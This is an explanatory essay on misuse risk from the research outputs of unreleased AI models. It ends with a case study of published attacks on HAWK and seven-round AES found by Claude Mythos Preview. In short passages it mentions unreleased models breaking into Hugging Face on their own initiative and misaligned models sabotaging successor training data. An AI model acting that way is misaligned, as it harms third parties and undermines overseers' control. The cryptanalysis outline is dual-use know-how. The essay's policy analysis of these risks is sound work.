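# Misuse risk from the research outputs of unreleased AI models

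## Unreleased AI models and what leaves the companies that use them

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, usually use a new model on their own projects before they release it to customers, and they never release some models at all. People outside the company cannot query or download an unreleased model, but they can read the papers it helped write, install the software it helped repair and later use the newer models it helped build. The misuse risk from research outputs is the risk that someone uses one of these products to do serious harm, without ever having access to the model itself.

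An unreleased model is an AI model used by the company that made it or by a few chosen partners, but not available to the public. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a capability to cause serious harm. This excludes accidents and anything harmful a model does that nobody asked for.

### Why the strongest model works inside first

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that developed it. Researchers disagree about whether the term also covers models available outside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reserves it for a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately drops that condition, because a company may sell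 a model while also using it to generate training data or maintain the infrastructure on which the next model runs, and overseers need to know about those uses whether or not the model is sold. The broader definition is sensible for oversight, but misuse risk depends heavily on who can access the model, since an attacker with an account would have little need to wait for the research it produces. This section is therefore about internally deployed models that are also unreleased.

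The line between released and unreleased models is not always clear. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that staff may work with versions of a public model that have more capabilities or weaker safety filters than the version released under the same name.

Companies have several reasons to use new models internally before releasing them. The simplest is that testing takes time. Another is that researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour in an AI company, and a model that does part of their work helps the company build the next model sooner. Stix and colleagues argue that this lets the leading company extend its lead, which gives it a motive to release less. They expect some of the most capable systems to be used only inside the companies that built them.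 Delaney and colleagues also expect companies to be reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because competitors could buy them too.

The remaining reason to withhold a model is that releasing it would be dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find and exploit "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the software's maker, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, gives those skills as the main reason for withholding general release. The same skills help defenders, but broad access would also have helped attackers.

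Companies only partly disclose how long they keep a model internal before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes six months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch, with some safety testing starting earlier. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues cite three weeks of outside testing and conclude that the internal period has shortened. The evidence is thin, as they concede in a footnote, because three weeks is how long METR, an independent evaluation group, had the model. OpenAI's staff may have had it for much longer.

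The dates for Mythos Preview are firmer. Anthropic opened an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It had not taken this precaution with any earlier model. Anthropic officially announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but the announcement did not give outsiders access.

OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems on 1 August 2026, going by the date of Willison's blog entry (2026) about them, and credited them to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the release started on 3 September. So Astra was doing publishable research at least a month before any customer could use it, and probably earlier, since someone also had to write up and check the results. Each of these figures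 is a minimum, except GPT-4's, which is a round number from OpenAI.

By late 2026, unreleased AI models seem to have been far ahead of released ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. Staff were debating whether to keep future top models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous and the article does not quantify the gap, but some of their account can be checked because the companies have been publishing what these models produce.

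### What the models do there, and what comes out

Charnock and colleagues write that companies usually use unreleased models for coding, research assistance, evaluating other models, AI research and generating training data. The companies have described some of these uses themselves. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for later versions of Codex. Anthropic staff who used Mythos Preview estimated that it made them four times as productive on average, though people are not always good at judging how much faster a tool has made them.

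The use of unreleased models to help train released ones predates the current models. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade GPT-4's responses during training. The company wrote a rubric, for instance one that separated a refusal in the desired style from an evasive refusal or a harmful answer. A copy of the model sorted responses by that rubric, and the training process turned the grades into rewards. An unreleased GPT-4 therefore helped shape the GPT-4 that customers later used.

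Outside AI research, the most visible results are in looking for software flaws and proving theorems. In August 2026 an unreleased research version of Claude made progress on a problem close to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and the model raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic released *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) with the paper and computer-checkable proof code, and wrote that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. In November one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, presented a computer-checkable proof of the hypothesis, worked out with an unreleased version of Claude.

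A good deal leaves the building, then, while the model stays. It leaves in at least five forms.

Papers are the most familiar kind of output to leave these companies. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not released, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026). The papers fall into 372 groups of results, out of about 4,000 problems that the company had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of this work has no obvious harmful use. But the ten problems that Astra had solved in August included one in lattice cryptography, which underlies several encryption schemes designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists that result alongside others in geometry and group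 theory.

Code can be released with or without a paper. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof with millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reported that there was no formal paper yet and that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. No one will read all of it, but anyone with a computer can check it and build on it.

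The search for flaws produces software fixes, which reach ordinary people as routine updates. Training methods are harder to see. An algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or know-how that makes AI systems cheaper to train or more capable, may fit in a few pages and can spread without being published. OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists tacit knowledge passing between scientists among the things that can speed up AI development.

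Another of the five forms is a successor model, a new model whose code, data, methods or grading came partly from an earlier one. Mythos Preview is an example, since Anthropic trained it partly on synthetic data from other models. A successor model is the only one of the five forms that can answer questions.

Outputs also differ in how much of the model's know-how they contain. For each of Astra's ten results, OpenAI released a manuscript and a Lean proof. Willison noted that it also released a document, written by the model from its unpublished reasoning, that reconstructs how the proof came together. An account of how a proof was found may help readers with questions beyond the one the proof settles, so it could be more useful than the proof itself for a harmful application.

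A single output can also come from more than one model. OpenAI has described a physics collaboration in which GPT-5.2, a publicly available model, proposed a formula and an internal model then proved it. Anyone who reads the resulting paper benefits from both models' work.

### Two routes to the same capability

A research output is anything a model helps produce that can exist without the model. If the company deleted the model, a paper would still explain its result, a fix would still work and a successor model would still run.

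A person can therefore misuse an AI model's capabilities in two ways. The access route is misuse by someone who can query the model or has a copy of it. The output route is misuse by someone who has only the model's outputs.

If an unreleased model discovers a way to break a widely used cipher and the company publishes the method, a criminal who uses the paper to decrypt stolen files has taken the output route. If the company later sells access to the model and the criminal asks it to break a second cipher, the criminal has taken the access route. Access lets the criminal choose the target, ask again when the first attempt fails and get help with the tedious parts, whereas the paper provides one method for one cipher and the criminal must supply any skill needed to apply it. The company can train a model to refuse, watch how customers use it and close an account, but it has no such control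 over a paper somebody has already downloaded.

Whether a person has access to a model or only to its outputs depends on the model and the date. Through August 2026 the public could reach Astra's mathematics only through its outputs; in September the public gained access to the model too. A customer who queries a successor model has access to the successor, but has only an output of the unreleased model that helped build it, namely the successor itself. If the successor has acquired most of the earlier model's abilities, the distinction between access and outputs matters much less in practice.

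Mythos Preview is unreleased but no longer purely internal. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restrict them to defensive security work. An engineer at one of these organisations who turned the model against somebody else's network would be misusing it through direct access. Everyone else, including an attacker who studies the organisation's next security update, has only the model's outputs. Astra was briefly at a similar stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations first and for all paying subscribers within days.

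People who discuss unreleased models also raise three other dangers. Theft of a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, belongs to the access route because the thief then has the model itself. So does an employee's use of the model for a harmful purpose, even if no outsider ever learns that the model exists. Harm that a model does on its own initiative is not misuse by a person. Unreleased models did this kind of harm when they broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

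A misaligned model can also cause harm through its outputs. For example, it might corrupt the training data of its successor, which Acharya and Delaney call "successor sabotage" in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*. This harm would not count as misuse, because no human intended it.

Most writing on internal deployment is about theft, misuse and sabotage, the three dangers Acharya and Delaney warn of. Delaney and colleagues base their scheme on two sources of threat, rogue models and malicious insiders, and three bad outcomes: sabotaged research, catastrophic misuse by people within the company, and stolen weights. Stix and colleagues consider only loss of control and the undetected accumulation of power, and expressly set aside other misuse scenarios. The companies divide the subject in much the same way. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra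 and Sol* (2026), OpenAI describes its internal precautions as a response to malicious use by people and misaligned behaviour by models.

Each of these cases involves a failure in or around the company, such as a security breach, a disloyal employee or a misbehaving model. Research outputs can lead to misuse without any such failure. A company with secure weights, honest staff and an obedient model can deliberately publish a result for good scientific or commercial reasons, and the public that can read it includes a few people who mean harm. How much misuse risk remains if outsiders cannot query the model?

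## Why keeping a model internal may not end misuse risk

The usual view is that keeping a model internal leaves little misuse risk, because people who cannot use a model cannot misuse it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI, states this view. It defines misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and its strategy is to keep such users away from dangerous capabilities.

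Under the plan, the company first tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could, the company trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, restricts its riskiest abilities to vetted users and protects its weights from theft. Staff then try to misuse the model themselves, with advantages a criminal would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences. If they still fail, the company has some evidence that outsiders would fail too. These steps only address people who query the model or try to steal it. A model that outsiders cannot query would do very well on such a test, even if the papers it helped write contained dangerous information.

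Shah and colleagues consider more than access to models in two places. They want companies to use AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly repairing flaws in critical infrastructure. A repair stops attackers whether they learned the method from a paper or from a model. They also list as a limitation of their approach that AI scientists might "develop new offense-dominant technologies", which help attackers more than defenders. They leave this to later work, arguing that AI capabilities rarely improve suddenly, so developers should have warning. They wrote this in April 2025. By October 2026 an unreleased model had produced hundreds of mathematics papers, so AI scientists of a sort already exist, though mathematics is very different from weapons research.

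*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation group METR in January 2025, disputes the assumption that a model poses no danger until customers have it. It compares testing before release to crash-testing cars, an approach that makes sense if most of the danger comes from customers using the product. But theft, misuse by employees and misbehaviour by the model itself can all do harm before release. METR includes the theft of "algorithmic secrets", which a thief could use to build a similar model. These secrets are close to research outputs, but a company can also give them away by publishing them.

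Anthropic has made a vaguer version of this point. A spokesperson told Mills, for the November 2026 Axios article on unreleased models, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility also covers training and its own use of models, and mentioned delaying the training of a recent model to allow more security work. Publishing a model's outputs is arguably a way of using it, but the spokesperson's example is about security, and most of the article is about models that their makers struggle to control.

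Mills also describes a remedy that some people favour, in which companies would keep their most capable models to themselves and give outsiders products for business, science and mathematics instead. The public, including anyone who wanted to misuse the models, would then get most of its benefit from them through their outputs.

### The argument from outputs

The case against relying on secrecy alone has four premises:

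1. An unreleased model produces things that people outside the company could not yet produce.
2. Some of those things leave the company.
3. They work without the model.
4. Some of the people who receive them will use them to do harm.

If all four are true, a model can still help criminals even if the company never releases it. This conclusion is modest, since it would hold even if only one paper in ten thousand helped one criminal. The disputes worth having are about how much the research helps criminals.

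Much of what an unreleased model writes is ordinary code that any good engineer could have written. Where the model is ahead, rivals and released models catch up, so the danger from releasing its outputs is often temporary. One way to measure that danger is lead time, which is how much earlier a harmful actor can do something because a company released an output. OpenAI's proofs of August 2026 reached readers about a month before they could have asked Astra directly. If OpenAI had kept Astra internal, the lead would have lasted until another model or a human mathematician solved the same problems. The argument that the danger is temporary is therefore weakest for the models that companies withhold longest, which probably include the most dangerous ones.

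Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject this defense. Every group can use it, so they tell researchers to ask instead: "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is good advice for someone deciding whether to publish, but it is less helpful for estimating the harm from a single release. If a rival really would have published a week later, the release gave attackers only one extra week.

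A simpler objection to the claim that outputs leave the company is that a company that can keep a model secret can also keep its results secret. Researchers do expect considerable secrecy. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

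But the interviewees also described pressures in the other direction, including the need to make money, insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting. One of them expected companies to keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained on the larger models' outputs, a method called distillation. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that companies may do better by selling products built with their best models than by selling the models. In either case, a company that withholds a model has more reason to release what the model makes, because it still has to recover the cost of training. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that internal deployment decisions "determine tomorrow's external capabilities".

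The objection still has some merit, because companies choose what to release and can hold back anything that looks dangerous. A harmful output would get out only if reviewers missed the danger or the company decided that the benefits justified releasing it.

### What an output can do without the model

By definition, people can use a research output without the model, but it may not work very well. For example, a cryptography paper doesn't decrypt anything by itself, and readers can't prompt it for another attempt.

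*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes software as both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use without having a copy. This distinction explains many of the differences between giving access to a model and publishing its outputs. A company that serves a model over the internet lets people use the tool but keeps the information. When it publishes an output, it gives away the information in that output. The table compares access and outputs on five properties.

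| Property | Querying a company's model | Holding an output |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Covers any task within the model's abilities | Covers one task, plus whatever a skilled reader can adapt it to |
| Safeguards | The model may refuse, and filters may block its answer | None remain, apart from anything the company removed before release |
| Monitoring | The company can see requests and answers | The company may know who downloaded it, but rarely what they did with it |
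| Reversal | The company can close an account or withdraw an ability | Copies stay in circulation |
| Skill | The model can supply much of the missing expertise | Ranges from almost none, for a finished program, to an expert's, for a proof |

Someone with a stolen copy of a model has the generality described in the middle column, but without the safeguards, monitoring or reversal listed there. The same is true of someone using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

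GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is a useful test because the company rented out the model and also published the research behind it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and describes how much control OpenAI had over the model. Developers needed approval before launching an application. By March 2021 GPT-3 was generating about 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for staff to read, so OpenAI built automatic tools to look for particular kinds of misuse. In April 2021 it emerged that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring caught this, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter.

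OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-3 access had gaps. Liam Porr, an undergraduate without access, found a doctoral student who would run his prompts and send back the results. Porr published these as self-help articles for about two weeks, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. He stopped without OpenAI intervening. Outputs should therefore be compared with the imperfect control that companies have over access in practice.

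OpenAI had no control over its research after publishing it. It had delayed the GPT-3 paper and related papers on scaling laws, which measure how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. One employee told Shevlane that staff routinely asked what a paper's effects would be, but that the arguments on both sides were often too abstract to settle. Several Chinese groups later built similar models. Connor Leahy, another interviewee, thought publishing the paper had done "99.9% of the damage" of GPT-3. The number is rhetorical, and critics of the papers worried about faster progress towards human-level AI rather than about criminals. Even so, GPT-3 is a clear case of a company closely controlling the use of its model while other people acted on its ideas.

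Shevlane doubts that a company can publish only the harmless part of technical know-how, because there is "no sweet spot" at which readers know enough for the good uses only. When Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT, they left out the code that produced text because they worried about offensive answers. Users could either get no text from it or find substitute code online and get all of its answers, including offensive ones.

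Some outputs may allow a better middle ground between publishing and withholding than DialoGPT did. If a model breaks a cipher, the people who rely on it need to know it is unsafe, but they can switch to another without learning how the attack works. The company could announce the break and withhold the method, at least for a while.

How much the missing controls matter depends on the output. Anthropic cannot recall the August 2026 result on the zeros connected with the Riemann hypothesis or see who reads it, but this hardly matters because the proof has no known application and no obvious harmful use. It is harder to judge what a later researcher might build on it. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend assessing the line of research to which a paper belongs. In their example, when OpenAI held back part of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, critics objected that its text was too hard to steer for use in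 disinformation. Later models that accepted a title or other details about the article had already begun to solve that problem.

A working attack program may take almost no skill to use, since the expertise is already in the code, and it has no way to refuse harmful uses. But it works only against software with a particular flaw. Once the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the update, the program no longer works on their machines, and an attacker without access to the model cannot ask it for a new one.

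The record of reasoning that OpenAI released with its ten August results falls between a proof and a program. It is more general than a proof because it may help with neighbouring problems. Using it takes more skill than using a program, although readers can now ask a public AI model to explain the difficult parts. Because the model reconstructed its reasoning afterwards, the record may leave out what a reader would most need. An experiment could test how much the record adds by giving some researchers the proof alone and others both the proof and the record, then comparing how well the two groups do on a related problem.

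### True information that helps people do harm

The remaining premise is that some recipients will use an output to do harm. The standard term for this is "information hazard", which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *What are information hazards* explains that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, the harm can fall on people other than the person who learns the information, and that these cases are perhaps the most worrying.

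Bostrom classifies the hazards partly by what kind of information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb could be enough for a capable team, and sometimes just knowing that somebody has succeeded helps. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because an adversary who doesn't know which of countless ways to do harm to try can avoid much of the search by noticing what the defenders are worried about.

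Announcing that a cipher is broken while withholding the method warns users to switch, but it also alerts attackers that an attack exists and is worth looking for. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview raised a similar problem, since it revealed that an AI model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. METR concedes in a footnote that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides some security, though the group favours more disclosure overall. Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

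Processes can spread, not only facts. Bostrom gives the example of a company whose processes give it an advantage until a competitor imitates them. Similarly, people who read a record of how a model solved a problem could copy the approach and ignore the result.

In the paper, Bostrom also imagines a country with much better weapons than its enemies. It could invest heavily in research to extend its lead, but discoveries leak, and they may leak faster as the gap widens. Perhaps no country can keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond what its enemies have. Faster research would then leave the lead unchanged and give everyone more destructive weapons sooner. Bostrom offers this as a possibility, without data. If AI research worked the same way, a company whose unreleased models were far ahead could not keep a large store of secret methods for long, and its research outputs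 would get out even if it tried to publish nothing.

Still, Bostrom does not recommend secrecy as a rule. Often the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are much larger than the harm. Policies that restrict information have often served special interests, and people with access to secrets tend to gain status from them. The same caution applies to AI companies, since a company that keeps a training method secret for safety reasons also keeps it from competitors.

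### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Bostrom does not try to estimate how often information does more harm than good. Shevlane and Dafoe ask the narrower question of whether publishing research that people could misuse increases or reduces misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe, responding to the argument over GPT-2, doubted that lessons about disclosing software flaws carried over to AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before the public. OpenAI's critics also used arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and justified publishing the research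 by arguing that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that partial publication was futile.

In their account, a publication helps attackers only if it gives them knowledge that they can use and would otherwise lack. Attackers might have found the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers. They might never notice the paper, or might not understand it. Even if they understand it, it may be only one of many things they need. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, because the design of a detector may show them how to evade it.

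Defenders also benefit only from information that is new to them and that they can use, but having it is not enough. Someone has to look for a remedy, an effective one has to exist, and the people at risk have to adopt it. Adoption is easy when one company can change a website's code, but much harder when a certain kind of lock has to be replaced in every building that uses it.

A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not skilled enough to have discovered it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A new scientific insight most helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while code is more helpful to people who could not have written it from the paper. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the zone includes almost every expert.

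If nobody outside a company can match its unreleased model, even a well-funded state agency may often learn something from the model's research. Public AI models probably also allow less skilled people to benefit, by helping them understand and apply what they read. Publication can therefore help a wider range of both attackers and defenders, which makes the decision to publish more important but doesn't determine which side gains more.

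Whether publishing research helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on the remedies available. For software flaws, Shevlane and Dafoe think publication often favours defenders if the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks. It removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so publication helps them less.

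Mechanical locks are a good contrast. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the system, building by building. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Nuclear research is even worse for defenders, because the design of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

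Shevlane and Dafoe compare much AI research to research on flaws in locks rather than in software, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. When they wrote, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no update can remove that weakness. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening every telephone call for artificial voices would be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that the security value of publishing AI research will be negative "in a significant fraction of cases". This conclusion concerns security alone, so a publication that helps attackers on balance may still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic benefits.

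The outputs of unreleased models do not clearly belong on either side of this contrast. Many are software flaws and repairs, for which the theory most favours disclosure. But its case for disclosure depends on attackers probably being able to find the flaws themselves, which is less likely when nobody had found them before a more capable model did. It also depends on repairs spreading easily, and attackers can sometimes study a repair before everybody has installed it. However, AI can help defenders write repairs faster. For mathematics, the worry about social habits mostly does not apply, and the important question is whether a result threatens a system that would be slow to replace.

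Later work has reframed the question more than it has answered Shevlane and Dafoe. In 2022 Shevlane argued that discussions of publication focused too much on which information to share, when developers could also let people use a system remotely. Remote access works well for a model but less well for a proof or a paper, whose whole value to the reader is the information. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, later cited the 2020 theory in their account of misuse, but applied it to the help a person gets from using an AI system, not to the research the system produces.

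A company could respond by withholding its models' outputs as well. Attackers would get less help, but so would defenders, who also need to know what to prepare for. Stix and colleagues point out that outsiders can notice progress in a released model by using it, while improvements in an internal one may stay hidden and leave governments unprepared. Published results are a partial substitute for using the model. Outsiders know how good OpenAI's unreleased model is at mathematics largely because the company published its papers.

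## Published attack research: the HAWK and AES results

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic systems that Claude Mythos Preview had found. They are the clearest case so far of a company publishing attack research by an unreleased model. The model had earlier found errors in encryption software, which programmers can correct. The new attacks exploit the mathematics of the systems, so they would work even against software with no errors.

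One attack is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other is on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affects any system in use.

### How the HAWK attack works

A digital signature lets people check who sent a message. The sender signs with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Browsers use signatures to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank. Anyone who worked out the bank's secret key from its public key could impersonate the bank.

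Large quantum computers, if built, could break most of the signature schemes in use today. In 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, asked cryptographers for more schemes that would resist such attacks. HAWK was one of nine candidates still under consideration in May 2026, and the only one built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Summary of the HAWK attack* compares the secret key to a tidy description of a grid and the public key to a scrambled description of it. Scrambling the description is easy, but cryptographers believe unscrambling it is extremely hard.

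Part of the attack was already known. In *HAWK* (2025), van Gent and Pulles proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid could halve HAWK's security in bits (each bit doubles the work an attack takes). Nobody had shown how to find such a symmetry until Mythos Preview found a way to compute one from the public key.

HAWK's secret key is a two-by-two matrix, B, whose entries are sums of powers of a number ζ that equals 1 when raised to a certain power. Replacing ζ with −ζ preserves addition and multiplication and gives a flipped key, τ(B). The attack looks for V = B⁻¹τ(B), the matrix that converts the key into its flipped copy. The attacker doesn't know B, but Straznickas and Weis prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that V is one of the shortest vectors in a grid that anyone can compute from the public key. The attacker builds this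 grid, searches for its shortest vectors, picks out V with a simple test and uses it to construct a key that signs as well as the original. The earlier attacks that Straznickas and Weis know of used a different symmetry, which gives a larger grid.

The search takes most of the computation, and the number of operations it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions searched at once. A common estimate for d dimensions is 2^(0.292d) operations. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduces d from 211 to 129. According to Anthropic's announcement, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key falls from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The paper's own figure for the old attack is 2^62, which makes the factor about 17 million.

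The attack became practical in both cases. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic's program should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. A job 67 million times longer would take about 28,000 years.

HAWK's designers provided HAWK-256 only as a practice target for other cryptographers. In the versions meant for real use, the estimated number of operations an attack needs falls from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. A machine running a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years to perform 2^108 operations.

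### How the AES attack works

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a symmetric cipher such as AES, the sender and receiver share one key. AES-128, the version that Mythos Preview studied, puts each block of data through ten nearly identical rounds of scrambling. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin, and the new attack works on a seven-round version.

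*Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, presents the attack as an improvement on one from 2013. The attacker first compiles an enormous table of patterns that the middle four rounds can produce. They then guess the parts of the key that control the outer rounds, use each guess to undo those rounds, and look up the result in the table. A match means the guess is probably right.

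Every extra byte of the key that the attacker has to guess multiplies the work by 256. In 2010 researchers avoided guessing one byte by storing the patterns in a form that this byte doesn't affect. Mythos Preview did the same for a second byte, using the algebraic formula behind AES's byte-substitution table. Anthropic calls this step the "Möbius bridge". At first, calculating the new form cancelled the saving, but the model found shortcuts. The estimated work fell from 2^99 encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, so the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on the counting method.

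Those figures come from counting table lookups. Nasr and Carlini also timed the main steps of both attacks on one machine. By that measure, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times faster than a version of it with the same programming improvements.

The attack is still far from practical. A victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing under a single key, which would take more than a million years at a billion billion messages a second. The 2013 attack needed just as many. Both attacks have a variant that uses fewer messages and more memory. The largest of the data, time and memory requirements is 2^99 for the 2013 variant and 2^96.3 for the new one, a reduction by a factor of about 6.5.

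The HAWK result is much more important because it ended the scheme's chances of becoming a standard, whereas the AES result is a modest advance in a long line of research.

### Finding the attacks and checking them

Each attack cost roughly $100,000 in model use at Anthropic's customer prices. For HAWK, several copies of Mythos Preview worked together for about 60 hours, including time spent testing the attack, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Their input was mostly advice on managing the project. One copy of the model labeled the key idea infeasible before another made it work.

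Anthropic first had to persuade the model to look for new attacks on AES, because it kept replying that researchers had studied the cipher too thoroughly for anyone to improve on their attacks. Anthropic's researcher answered with messages such as "we want to find new attacks", which contained no technical help. The model found the Möbius bridge after about three days and spent a few more refining the attack, writing about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total.

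Checking the AES attack took much longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The work took several hundred hours, including the time they spent learning the field and writing the paper. Nasr and Carlini think they could have finished the paper about ten times faster if software could check this kind of attack automatically.

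Nobody can run the full attack, so Nasr and Carlini tested it on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. They then ran it on real seven-round AES, using their knowledge of the key to skip the two parts that would take too long, and recovered 50 keys out of 50. A computer-checked proof covers one property of the method, under idealised assumptions. Six outside cryptographers commented on a draft, and five of them had worked on the earlier attacks that this one extends. Even so, *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) noted two days after publication that broad independent review had only just begun.

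The HAWK result was far easier to check, because anyone with a large enough server can run the program and see whether the recovered key produces valid signatures. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reported that a cryptographer on NIST's public mailing list confirmed the result within about five hours of the announcement.

AI models produce many convincing results that turn out to be wrong, but having to check them would do little to slow down criminals. A criminal needs an attack that runs, and an attack that runs is easy to check. The AES attack can't be run in practice, which made it hard to check and also makes it useless to a criminal. Publication also spares readers much of the checking, because the company has already done it.

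### What readers could do with the release

Anthropic released a benchmark and, a week later, two papers, code, the researcher's prompts and a record of the model's reasoning. These materials help readers in different ways.

The HAWK paper gives specialists the whole method. It also explains which related designs would have the same weakness, and why Falcon, another lattice signature scheme, does not. Designers can use this to avoid the weakness, and attackers could use it to find targets if anybody had built a product on a vulnerable design. Cryptographers may be able to extend the AES paper's technique to other ciphers with similarly structured substitution tables.

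The HAWK code requires the least skill to use. It runs with a single command and outputs a key that can forge signatures. However, it accepts only HAWK-256 keys, which nobody uses to protect anything. A good programmer could remove the restriction, but searching for a larger key would still take millions of years.

The prompts are only a few sentences long and contain no cryptography. A reader learns from them that a model may give up on a problem it can solve, and that simple encouragement may be enough to change this. This is useful only to someone with a capable model, though not necessarily Mythos Preview.

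The reasoning record covers the session in which the model found the Möbius bridge. According to Anthropic's *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026), the model rewrote the original record for clarity, keeping every action but summarising the programs it ran and their results. Other copies of the model had already tried about 200 variants of known attacks on six-round AES without beating the best published one, so the new assignment, which the record describes in detail, ruled out the five known families of attack and called for an entirely new kind. It included nine suggested directions, and the model was to study one idea in depth and work out why it failed before moving on. The model had 30 processor cores, 24 hours and access to the other copies' notes. The record summarises many of the dead ends those copies had found.

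Readers cannot repeat that session without Mythos Preview, but they could give a public model a similar assignment on a different cipher, although a weaker model might make no progress. The session record is probably the most useful material Anthropic released for attacking targets other than HAWK and AES.

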